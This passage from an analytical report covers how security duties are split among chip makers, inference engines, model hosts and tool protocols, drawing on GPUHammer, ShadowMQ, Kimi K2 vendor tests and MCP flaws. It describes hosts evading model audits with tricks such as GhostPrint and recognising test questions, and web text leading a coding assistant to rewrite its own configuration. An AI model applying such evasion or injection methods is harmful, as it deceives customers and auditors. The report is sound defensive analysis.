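Other parts of the framework soften this. CoSAI's definition of a model provider includes anyone who significantly modifies an existing model for distribution, so a fine-tuner that publishes its version is accountable for it. CoSAI's notes on rented machines make the customer fully accountable for the behaviour of models it runs there. But those notes conflict with the fine-tuning row when a hospital fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own staff and runs it on rented machines. The notes are surely the better guide, because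 the hospital chose the data and can test the result.

The framework gives chip makers no role of their own, although one of its contributors worked at Intel. The cloud or platform provider is accountable for computing infrastructure, so it has to pursue the manufacturer if a processor is faulty. This helps customers that rent machines, because they have one firm to complain to. A company that buys its own processors gets no guidance on what to demand from the manufacturer. Developers of free inference engines are in a similar position to chip makers, because the serving role covers whoever runs the software, not the people who wrote it.

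### The Cloud Security Alliance and the Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, has a much more detailed scheme. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) contains 247 control objectives, each with an assigned owner, in 18 domains. The model security domain includes protecting a model's weights and resisting prompt injection. The matrix has five roles: cloud provider, model provider, application provider, customer, and "orchestrated service provider", which runs the platforms that connect models to a company's systems. It has no separate role for chip makers either.

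The Alliance also gives firms a way to show that they have security controls in place. A firm can complete a 320-question questionnaire, submit its answers to a public registry, and then have an outside auditor check its controls. This gives customers better evidence than the supplier's word. But small application builders may find the process expensive, and an audit of each firm's controls could still miss a weakness that appears only when the firms' products work together.

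A firm that follows the matrix does not necessarily comply with the law. Bregkou reports that 50 of the 247 objectives have a full counterpart in the European Union's AI Act, 112 have a partial one and 85 have none. Many of those 85 probably concern ordinary security, such as protecting data centres, which the Act does not cover in detail. These figures measure how much of the matrix the Act covers, not how much of the Act a firm would satisfy by following the matrix.

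On 22 June 2026, less than a month after CoSAI's framework came out, the Cloud Security Alliance published a separate proposal for agents, the *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). The Alliance considered the five roles insufficient for systems that act on their own, remember earlier sessions and hand work to other agents. *Agent 3SRM* introduces an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything an agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. The model also traces accountability through any chain of sub-agents the agent passes work to.

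Responsibility for the same agent can fall on different parties under the two schemes. CoSAI imagines a financial firm whose agent negotiates contracts with suppliers and commits the firm to terms the agent had no authority to accept. The framework treats supplier negotiation as an example of level 4 autonomy, so the agent platform supplier and the application builder would share accountability for the agent's behaviour, while the financial firm would answer for the limits it set. Under the Alliance's proposal, the Agent Owner would answer for the whole result. The name suggests that the owner is the organisation using the agent, which here would be the financial firm.

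There is a good case for having an owner. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, argues that cloud charts divided responsibility by infrastructure layer, but that agents call for accountability for the decisions and outcomes a whole chain of firms produces. An owner provides that accountability even when each component worked as intended, and has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully and demand information from them.

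However, the owner may be badly placed to prevent the harm. A large bank can insist on testing an agent before it signs a contract, but the pharmacy probably could not. CoSAI is right to assign more of the duty to the firms that build and run autonomous agents. The two approaches could be combined if the owner were accountable to outsiders and its suppliers owed it specific duties by contract. The pharmacy would still need enough bargaining power to get those duties into the contract.

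### What a voluntary chart can do

Some of the demand for charts comes from people who report security flaws. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* says that researchers at the author's company spent six to eight months finding flaws that let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or tamper with an AI system's memory. When they reported the flaws, vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem was not theirs. The vendors accepted responsibility for the model but called prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error "out of scope".

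The author's company is in the security business, so it has an interest in persuading readers that AI products are insecure. The article names no vendors and doesn't count reports or refusals, so it is hard to know how common the problem is. Vendors may also be right to refuse some reports, since they can't repair every customer's website. Still, the complaint fits the Salesforce dispute, and CoSAI's framework would help with part of the problem. A researcher could point out that the framework makes model developers accountable for susceptibility to prompt injection, and that Anthropic and Meta contributed to it, but couldn't make them accept the report. The framework is not a formal standard, and CoSAI says it does not necessarily represent all its members' views.

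A chart has more force once firms write it into their contracts. In the first 30 days of CoSAI's plan for adopting the framework, an organisation lists its AI systems and suppliers and identifies unclear boundaries of responsibility. Over the next 90 days, it updates its contracts with suppliers, writes incident response plans and rehearses them with its suppliers. If the pharmacy did this, it would know before a leak who can switch off the chatbot, who has the logs and who must tell customers.

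The framework also specifies evidence that an organisation should collect. For level 4 and 5 agents, this includes testing the off switch every month or after each deployment. These steps could limit the harm from a failure even if the firms never agreed on who caused it. CoSAI also claims, without giving evidence, that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents". Amazon's division of duties was clear about firewall settings and permissions, but the company and two senators still disagreed about the Capital One breach.

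Contracts bind only the firms that sign them. The pharmacy can ask its application builder to accept CoSAI's division of duties, and the builder can ask its model host to do the same. Neither can impose duties on the volunteers who wrote a free inference engine, or on a chip maker it has no contract with. The patient is not a party to these agreements either. CoSAI acknowledges that its framework sets no consequences for failure and leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to law, contracts and organisations' own policies. An injured patient who sued for negligence might use the framework as evidence of what a careful application builder would have done, but a court could disagree.

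## Chip makers: memory faults in NVIDIA graphics processors

CoSAI's decision to leave chip makers out works well enough when the cloud provider can replace a faulty chip, but less well when the weakness is in the chip's design and the remedy is a setting that someone else has to change. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto found such a weakness in an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

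### How one bit can ruin a model

A GPU's memory stores each bit, a one or a zero, as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. If a program accesses one row repeatedly, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Engineers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. It is a security risk because one program can use it to change another program's data without permission.

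In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to show the effect on a separate graphics card. They tested the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and flipped eight bits across four sections of its memory. They then tried four of the flips on five well-known image-recognition models: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. Two of the flips each cut the models' average accuracy from about 71% to less than 0.1%, which is no better than chance with 1,000 categories. The other two flips made almost no difference.

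The damage depends on which part of a number the flip hits. Each weight in these models was stored in 16 bits, some for the number's digits and others for its exponent, which sets its scale. The harmless flips were in the digits, while the damaging ones changed the top bit of the exponent from zero to one, which multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps the numbers around it.

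The accuracy figures are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, although eight were enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy. The attacker's program had to share the GPU with the victim's, and the card's error correction had to be off. When the researchers stored the models as 32-bit numbers, none of their flips hit the critical bit. They did not test language models. A chatbot damaged this badly would probably produce obvious nonsense, and the pharmacy would take it offline. A smaller error in the weights could be more dangerous to a patient because nobody would notice it.

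### Who should have turned on error correction

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits alongside the data, so the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. It would have stopped the 2025 attack, but on the A6000 it is optional and normally off. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on used 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes, and slowed machine-learning programs by between 3% and 10%.

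The researchers told NVIDIA about the flaw in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed it, and in July advised customers to make sure error correction was on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from several generations, and that nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw. The advice was sound, but whoever ran the card had to carry it out and accept the loss of speed.

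NVIDIA could have changed the default instead. The case for doing so is weaker than it was for Amazon's metadata service, because error correction reduces speed and usable memory for every user. An architect who renders buildings on her own workstation has little reason to accept that loss. NVIDIA also does not know which of its cards strangers will end up sharing, whereas a cloud company does, because it decides to share them and earns money from doing so. On what was known in 2025, the cloud company had the strongest duty to turn on error correction for shared cards.

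NVIDIA was still partly responsible. It supplies software that cloud providers use to divide a card's time between customers, and it could presumably have made that software check that error correction was on before sharing a card.

A tenant's responsibility depends on its cloud provider. Amazon and Google let customers switch error correction off on the machines they rent, according to Lin and colleagues, and a customer that does so to gain speed takes on the risk itself. But *GPUBreach* (2026), a follow-up study, found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. For another study, the Toronto group used cloud cards from a provider that gave them no way to turn it on. A customer there would be unable to follow NVIDIA's advice. The pharmacy has no GPU settings to inspect and would have to ask its application builder to ask the model host.

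### When error correction was no longer enough

Three 2026 studies, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, extended the attack beyond corrupting data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that their attacks could, in some cases, take control of the whole host computer. Error correction still stopped them.

Error correction did not stop the next attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, and produced between 500 and 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as earlier attacks. With that many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. Error correction can detect two but not repair them, and with three it can produce a wrong value without any warning. On an A6000 with error correction on, the researchers caused an unrepairable error about once an hour. Each of these errors stops every program on the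 card until someone resets it, and the researchers estimate that a cloud machine under such an attack would be down for more than five hours a day. They also took control of the host computer.

Newer chips look safer. According to the 2025 study, the H100, B100 and RTX 5090, like the older A100, have error correction built into the memory chips and on by default. *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards* (Hellstrom, 2025) says the same of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations. The GPUThor researchers found no flips on the newer cards they tested, or on cards with the type of memory used in data-centre chips. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that those chips are immune. Built-in correction can also fail if several bits flip together, and a year earlier the same group had found only eight flips on the A6000.

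NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for researchers, passed it on to its members. All the measures NVIDIA recommends are for operators to carry out or buy. It advises them to combine error correction with a setting that limits which parts of the host's memory a card can reach, to monitor errors, and to review who shares each card. It also recommends data-centre products where operators need more assurance.

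That is partly unavoidable, because the flaw is in the hardware and a driver update cannot fully fix it. But the guidance is expensive to follow. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) notes that giving every tenant a separate card conflicts with the economics of companies that sell shared GPU time by the hour. Monitoring is also limited, because Lin and colleagues found in *GPUThor* that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops counting. Even a diligent operator could therefore be relying on a faulty counter that only NVIDIA can fix.

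The case for making cloud companies responsible for guarding against these faults is weaker than it was in 2025. A cloud company can still stop unrelated customers from sharing the older cards, and it should, since the danger to other tenants is now public knowledge. But only the chip maker and its memory suppliers can remove the weakness, and only in future products. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, had standardised some stronger protections by 2025, but the Toronto group knew of no commercial system using them at the time. Their 2026 paper reports that some cards with a newer type of memory now have one.

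NVIDIA does bear one cost, that of replacing worn-out cards. Its returns policy covers a card that develops too many unrepairable errors in one section of memory. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours, and the researchers warn that owners could deliberately wear out cards to get new ones. Replacing a card does not help a tenant who lost a week's work or a patient who acted on a corrupted answer.

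### Proposals to make chips report their location

Product liability law can hold the maker of a defective part liable, but most harmful AI products run on chips that work correctly. In the United States, the main proposals to give chip makers duties after a sale are about where the chips go. The government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 chips there in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and someone could divert it at any of these sales.

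NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with NVIDIA chips were being smuggled, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the government sets policy, that NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

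The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require more. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) that August called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them illegally. The mechanism could be in the chip's hardware or software, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count. The requirement could therefore end up being met by inspecting buildings, although many people describe it as one built into chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly argues that inspections should be random or at short notice, since a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence.

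The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still negotiating in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

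The most demanding option is a location check by "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because networks can be slow for many reasons.

Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compared pings with other methods, including satellite positioning and video inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise added that pings have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement.

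Accounts conflict on whether the industry considers pings practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account, which is based on conversations with no written record. NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm it. The company has built a voluntary tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), NVIDIA would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling. In his testimony, Huang said that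 the company had deployed it to help prevent smuggling.

### For and against using the chip layer

The best reason to regulate chip makers is that there are so few of them, whereas there are too many application builders to contact individually. NVIDIA alone had almost 90% of the GPU market, according to figures that Lin and colleagues cite, so a requirement on one company would reach most of the world's AI computing. Supporters also think location checks would help exporters. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of that name, argues that officials could approve more sales if they could tell where the chips ended up.

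The main objection to location checks is that a chip's location reveals little about its use. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Someone in China could also rent time on it over the internet. GPUs are general-purpose, so the same model of card can serve a hospital or a fraudster. Location checks therefore don't work as a way of policing what people do with AI. The objection is much weaker when the aim is to catch smugglers, because a chip in the wrong country is evidence of a crime whatever it is running. Officials would still have to follow up each alert, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency responsible as extremely short of resources.

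Security and privacy are harder to weigh. NVIDIA's slogan against such measures is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill forbids all of these, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. A company could still add one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology that contained such controls. Any location mechanism would also give attackers another component to probe, and the memory flaw shows how long a hardware mistake can last.

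Making chip makers responsible for what customers run would be far more intrusive than a ping that measures only distance, which is a modest intrusion. The chip behind the pharmacy's chatbot could sit in an approved data centre and pass every location check while the chatbot tells a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen. To prevent that, NVIDIA would have to see the questions and answers passing through its processors, a kind of surveillance that both NVIDIA and the bill's supporters say they oppose.

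## Inference engines and model hosts: copied security flaws and altered model behaviour

The chip behind the pharmacy's chatbot handles only numbers, so the inference engine turns the customer's question into numbers and the result back into words, using settings the model host chooses.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose the customer has mentioned the warfarin and now asks about ibuprofen. The engine first applies the chat template, a script that comes with the model. The template joins the application builder's instructions, the earlier messages and the new question into one text. It also adds markers that show who wrote each part and whose turn is next. If the marker for the model's turn is missing, the model may carry on writing as if it were the customer.

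The engine then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the model a number for each. If the host limits the length of a conversation by cutting the oldest messages, it may cut the mention of warfarin.

To save money, the engine processes many customers' requests together in a batch. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds as it goes, the totals can differ slightly. The difference rarely matters, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

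The host also chooses the numerical precision of the model's weights. Storing them in fewer bits, known as quantization, makes the model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse. A model with a trillion weights needs about two terabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and half a terabyte at four.

The model outputs a score for every possible next token, and the engine converts these scores into probabilities before picking a token. A setting called temperature controls how likely the engine is to pick lower-scoring tokens. Suppose a model is asked whether ibuprofen is safe and, at a temperature of 1, gives "no" an 80% chance and "yes" a 20% chance. At 0.5 the chance of "yes" falls to about 6%, and at 2 it rises to 33%.

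Finally, the engine looks for tool calls. To search the drug database, the model writes a request in a set format, and the search happens only if the engine recognises the request and passes it on.

In *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, an account of launching a new model, the model host Baseten attributes most quality problems to the ordinary code that handles templates, tokens and tool calls, and says quantization gets too much of the blame. Baseten has some interest in saying this because hosts save money by quantizing, but the Kimi K2 problems described below support it.

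### ShadowMQ

A large model may run on multiple machines that send each other messages. Several inference engines sent these messages with a library called ZeroMQ and packed them with pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickled message can contain instructions that the receiving machine carries out as it unpacks the message. This is acceptable among trusted machines, but an outsider who can reach the connection can run any program on the host's computer, and so read customers' questions or steal the model.

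Oligo Security, a firm that sells software for detecting such attacks, found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and later in several other engines. It named the pattern ShadowMQ, and The Hacker News (2025) covered its report in November.

| Software | Flaw reported or made public | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | September 2024 | Replaced pickle in October 2024 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | April 2025 | Added a check on who sent each message |
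| vLLM | May 2025 | Left the flaw in its old engine; the new one was unaffected |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle |
| SGLang | By November 2025 | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | By November 2025 | No fix |

Meta fixed its software 11 days after Oligo's report, according to a timeline from Cyber Florida. Oligo traced copying from vLLM to SGLang, whose vulnerable file opens with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and from both projects to Modular. Oligo found the flaw in Meta's code first, and The Hacker News calls it the root cause of the others, but the order of discovery doesn't show that vLLM or NVIDIA copied it from Meta.

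Oligo also lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, states that the maintainers "decided not to fix this issue". The repair would have been invasive, and the old engine was already off by default. The maintainers told anyone still using it across several machines to secure their network. The project's own advisory, from vLLM (2025), nonetheless lists 0.10.0 as the patched version. The decision was defensible because an attacker needed access to the host's network, few users ran the affected set-up, and new users got the safe engine without doing anything, unlike Amazon's customers after the Capital One breach.

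SGLang's maintainers did worse. In March 2026 the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers report flaws to software makers, published three more pickle flaws in SGLang. Orca Security reported at the time that the maintainers had not responded, although version 0.5.10 later fixed the flaws. The centre's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) followed in May, more than six weeks after the centre had notified the project, and the maintainers had neither replied nor released a patch. In July the centre published another, *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), again with no patch or reply. By then the maintainers had begun replacing pickle, but SGLang still used it by default.

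Most of these flaws matter only if a host has turned on a particular feature and left it reachable from an untrusted network. Some hosts probably have, since Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI services. Oligo didn't show how many ran a vulnerable engine.

### Who owes a duty for free code

Both vLLM and SGLang use the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use the code for free. In return, users accept it "as is", and the contributors disclaim liability as far as the law allows. Helen Nissenbaum's criticism of such disclaimers is much weaker when applied to a volunteer who gives the program away.

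SGLang's maintainers include people from Meta, NVIDIA, AMD and a company called RadixArk, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*, so it isn't only a volunteer project. They claim it runs on more than 400,000 GPUs and list xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS among its users. Paid engineers also make this mistake. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government agency's database, records another unsafe unpacking flaw in NVIDIA's engine, a year after NVIDIA fixed the one Oligo reported.

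The host has the strongest duty to prevent a break-in because it earns money from the engine and controls the network. Nearly all of the CERT Coordination Center's recommendations, such as closing the connection to outsiders, are for whoever runs the software to carry out. A host that leaves the connection open to the internet has little basis for blaming the engine's volunteer developers for a break-in.

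But only SGLang's maintainers can make a safe setting the default for everyone. Unpaid contributors could understandably stop publishing code if doing so exposed them to lawsuits, and EU law partly exempts open-source AI. It is much more reasonable to expect the large companies that depend on SGLang to pay someone to answer its security reports.

Developers who copy code take on a duty to track security fixes to the original. When vLLM's maintainers learned of their flaw, they had no list of the projects that had reused the file, but SGLang's developers knew where their code had come from and could have watched for fixes. According to Oligo, the unfixed flaws had no entry in the public catalogue that security teams use to find out what needs patching, so SGLang's users were also poorly placed to protect themselves.

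### The same model on different hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, and other companies began selling access to it. Users soon complained about tool calls. In a forum thread, *Groq kimi k2 tool call issues*, a customer of the host Groq reported that calls were failing, though everything had worked smoothly the day before. Groq's staff replied that they were rolling out fixes.

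Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a public test of such hosts. It sends each one the same 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. An F1 score measures how closely the two match in when they call tools. It combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Because the model picks its words partly at random, Moonshot's service averages 84% when compared with itself, so Moonshot accepts scores above 80%. The test also measures the share of tool calls that follow the required format.

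These are some of the results from 15 November 2025 for one version of Kimi K2:

| Host or engine | Tool calls made | Correct format | Same occasions as Moonshot (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
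| vLLM, tested directly | 1,325 | 76% | At least 80% |
| SGLang, tested directly | 1,269 | 73% | At least 80% |

Nebius's copy made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's. If the pharmacy's chatbot ran there, it might often answer a drug question without checking the database. Baseten and Together scored close to the plain open-source engines, so they may have been running those engines without an extra check on format. A host that scores well on one model may also score worse on another. DeepInfra got every call right on this version but only 87% right on Kimi K2 Thinking, tested on the same day.

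Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so it benefits when rivals look unreliable. Its test also counts any departure from its own service as a fault. But it published the testing program and half the requests, so others can check the results.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the test on vLLM and got only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. There were three causes. As a security precaution, vLLM ignored any option that the template didn't explicitly declare, which removed the marker for the model's turn. It also converted empty messages into a form that Kimi's template couldn't handle, which put stray code into the conversation. Finally, it discarded otherwise valid tool calls if their labels differed slightly from the official format.

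Responsibility for all this would be hard to assign to one party. vLLM's precaution was sensible, and Moonshot's template worked on Moonshot's own machines. Moonshot's service also corrected badly formed labels before the model saw them and prevented the model from calling unavailable tools, but neither safeguard was part of the weights that other hosts downloaded. After Moonshot corrected the template and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM, valid calls rose to 1,007. Another 318 still failed, many because vLLM had nothing to stop the model from calling unavailable tools.

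Hosts changed their systems as well. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap*, about the later Kimi K2.5, describes how the company kept the model from stopping partway through its reasoning and removed empty entries that had been disrupting it. Fireworks also fixed a fault that, under heavy load, sent customers blank answers marked as successful. Baseten, whose format score had been 72%, made passing Moonshot's test an early milestone before it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. These are the hosts' own accounts, but they suggest that publishing the scores helped.

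Moonshot AI also took on more of the work. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many bad results to the wrong sampling settings, and says Moonshot now fixes the temperature at 1 on its own service when the model is reasoning. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and helps the engines' developers fix faults. Fireworks uses Moonshot's recommended settings as defaults but lets customers change them, because developers expect that freedom. This seems a fair compromise if customers who change the temperature test the result.

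### Detecting an altered or swapped model

The faults in Kimi K2 look accidental, but a host could also cheat by serving a smaller or quantized model, which costs less to run. A customer who pays for the full model sees only the answers. Low precision is not in itself evidence of cheating, because Moonshot itself released Kimi K2 Thinking at four bits per weight (Willison, 2026).

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest host might avoid being caught. The host could send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real one. A customer who tests with published questions may therefore not find out which model answers their other requests.

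The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses ordinary questions. The auditor generates, say, 100 answers to each question with a trusted copy of the model, scores them along with the host's single answer, and notes where the host's answer ranks. If the host is running the same model, its answers should be spread evenly across the ranks. Bunching indicates that the host is running something different.

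That difference may have a harmless cause. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the inference engine changed the output even though the weights and sampling settings stayed the same. Its method first estimates the temperature the host is using, so that an unusual setting isn't mistaken for a different model.

Hidden instructions are harder to rule out. *AgentProv* (2026) tested nine services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model hosts, and compared the number of tokens each reported receiving with the number sent. Five reported more tokens than were sent, which suggests that the hosts had added text. The rank test flagged four of those five as different from the real model, and another common test flagged all five. Neither test could distinguish an added instruction from a substituted model, so a host that quietly added a safety warning to every request might fail.

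Dishonest hosts can also adapt to the tests. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) mentions GhostPrint, a technique that trains a weaker model to imitate the telltale responses of a stronger one. But if a host cooperates, auditors can verify what ran despite small numerical differences, according to API-TAIL's survey of earlier work.

These methods are of limited use to the pharmacy. A rank test needs a trusted copy of the model, which is expensive for a large open model and impossible for one whose developer keeps the weights private. *What the Middleman Delivers* takes a more practical approach to companies that resell access to models, comparing the accuracy of their answers with that of the official service without trying to identify the underlying model. The pharmacy's application builder could similarly test the chatbot by regularly asking it about known dangerous drug pairs, in varied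 wording. If the score dropped, the builder would have reason to complain, whatever the cause.

If hosts disclosed how they had changed a model, cheating would be easier to define. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, scores how closely a host's word probabilities match those of the developer's own service, and flags any score below 95 out of 100 as "quantized or modified". It rightly doesn't penalise a host that labels a model as quantized, because customers can reasonably choose a cheaper version if they know what they are buying.

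### Filters for downloaded weights

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests in training, and that behaviour is stored in its weights, but content filters are separate programs. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on vLLM gets no filter unless they add one.

The licences don't require safety filters. Kimi K2's is the standard MIT licence with an added rule about displaying the model's name in very large commercial products. It sets no conditions on safety and disclaims liability. The engine's Apache licence doesn't mention filters either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) covers the products that Moonshot runs, but not copies of the model running elsewhere.

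Kimi K3's licence gives Moonshot more influence over hosts. Willison quotes a clause requiring hosts with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that threshold. Moonshot could use these agreements to require filters, though the clause doesn't mention safety.

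Hosts pass duties on to their customers. Databricks makes customers responsible for complying with its terms for Kimi models, which forbid using the models to build a competing model. NVIDIA states on its Kimi K3 page that it neither owns nor developed the model, and refers users to its own trial terms and model agreement and to a "Modified MIT License". According to Willison, Kimi K3's licence no longer uses that name.

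CoSAI makes the model developer accountable for filtering, which can't work when the weights run on someone else's machines. It also gives whoever serves the model a duty to monitor, which is a better starting point. The host sees every request and could switch on a general filter for all its customers. Some customers would need to adjust it, since a filter that blocks questions about lethal doses would hinder a pharmacist, but they could do so deliberately. The host should also tell customers what it has added.

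A host can currently do well on Moonshot's test without any filter. The test's six parts cover settings, reading text in images, visual reasoning, mathematics, tool calls and programming, and none checks whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Adding a refusal test would be useful, but it wouldn't catch the warfarin answer, because a general filter wouldn't flag a polite recommendation to take ibuprofen. The application builder would have to add a check against the drugs the customer is taking.

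## Connecting models to tools: the dispute over the Model Context Protocol

An inference engine can pass on a model's request to search a database, but the application has to carry out the search. Developers used to write separate code for every tool they connected to a model. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any AI application use any tool that follows it. OpenAI and Google also adopted it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic continued to maintain the official software kits for building on MCP, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. By July 2026 developers were downloading those kits more than 400 million times a month, according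 to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### Starting a tool on the same machine

A tool that follows MCP runs as a small program called a server. The application can connect to a server over the internet, or it can start one on its own machine and exchange text with it directly. Developers call this local mode stdio, short for "standard input/output". The Agentic AI Foundation says MCP was originally designed for this setting, in which one application, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop, communicates with a program on the same computer.

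To start the program, the application reads a command from its configuration and passes it to the software kit, which has the operating system run it. The kit doesn't check that the command starts an MCP server. This is harmless when someone trustworthy wrote the configuration. If the pharmacy's application builder wrote a command that starts a search program for drug leaflets, no customer could change it. But if the builder later adds a web page where pharmacies can connect their own tools, and that page accepts any command, anyone who can open the page can run any program on the builder's server.

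### What OX Security found

In November 2025, OX Security, which sells software security tools, began looking for products in which untrusted configuration could reach this step. It published its findings on 15 April 2026. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the researchers made more than 30 private disclosures to software makers and ran commands on six live services. The company's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, since updated, lists 17 flaws in individual products, 12 of which have a CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws).

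Most of these products were applications for building or running AI agents, and some accepted configuration from people who had not logged in. In a related problem, text on a web page could lead a coding assistant to change its own configuration. Only Windsurf did so without asking the user to approve anything. OX also submitted a harmless test tool to 11 public directories of MCP tools. Nine published it without a security review, and only GitHub's rejected it, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability*.

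OX's estimates of how many systems are exposed are much less certain than its findings about particular products. It found about 7,000 servers at public internet addresses with the local mode active, and extrapolated to as many as 200,000 vulnerable servers. It also cites 150 million downloads, but one developer can download the same kit many times. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* says that any team using the local mode is exposed. That is too broad, since an attacker cannot change the command in an application that fixes it. OX sells protection against this pattern, so it benefits from large estimates. Still, its six working demonstrations on real services show that the danger was real.

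### What Anthropic said

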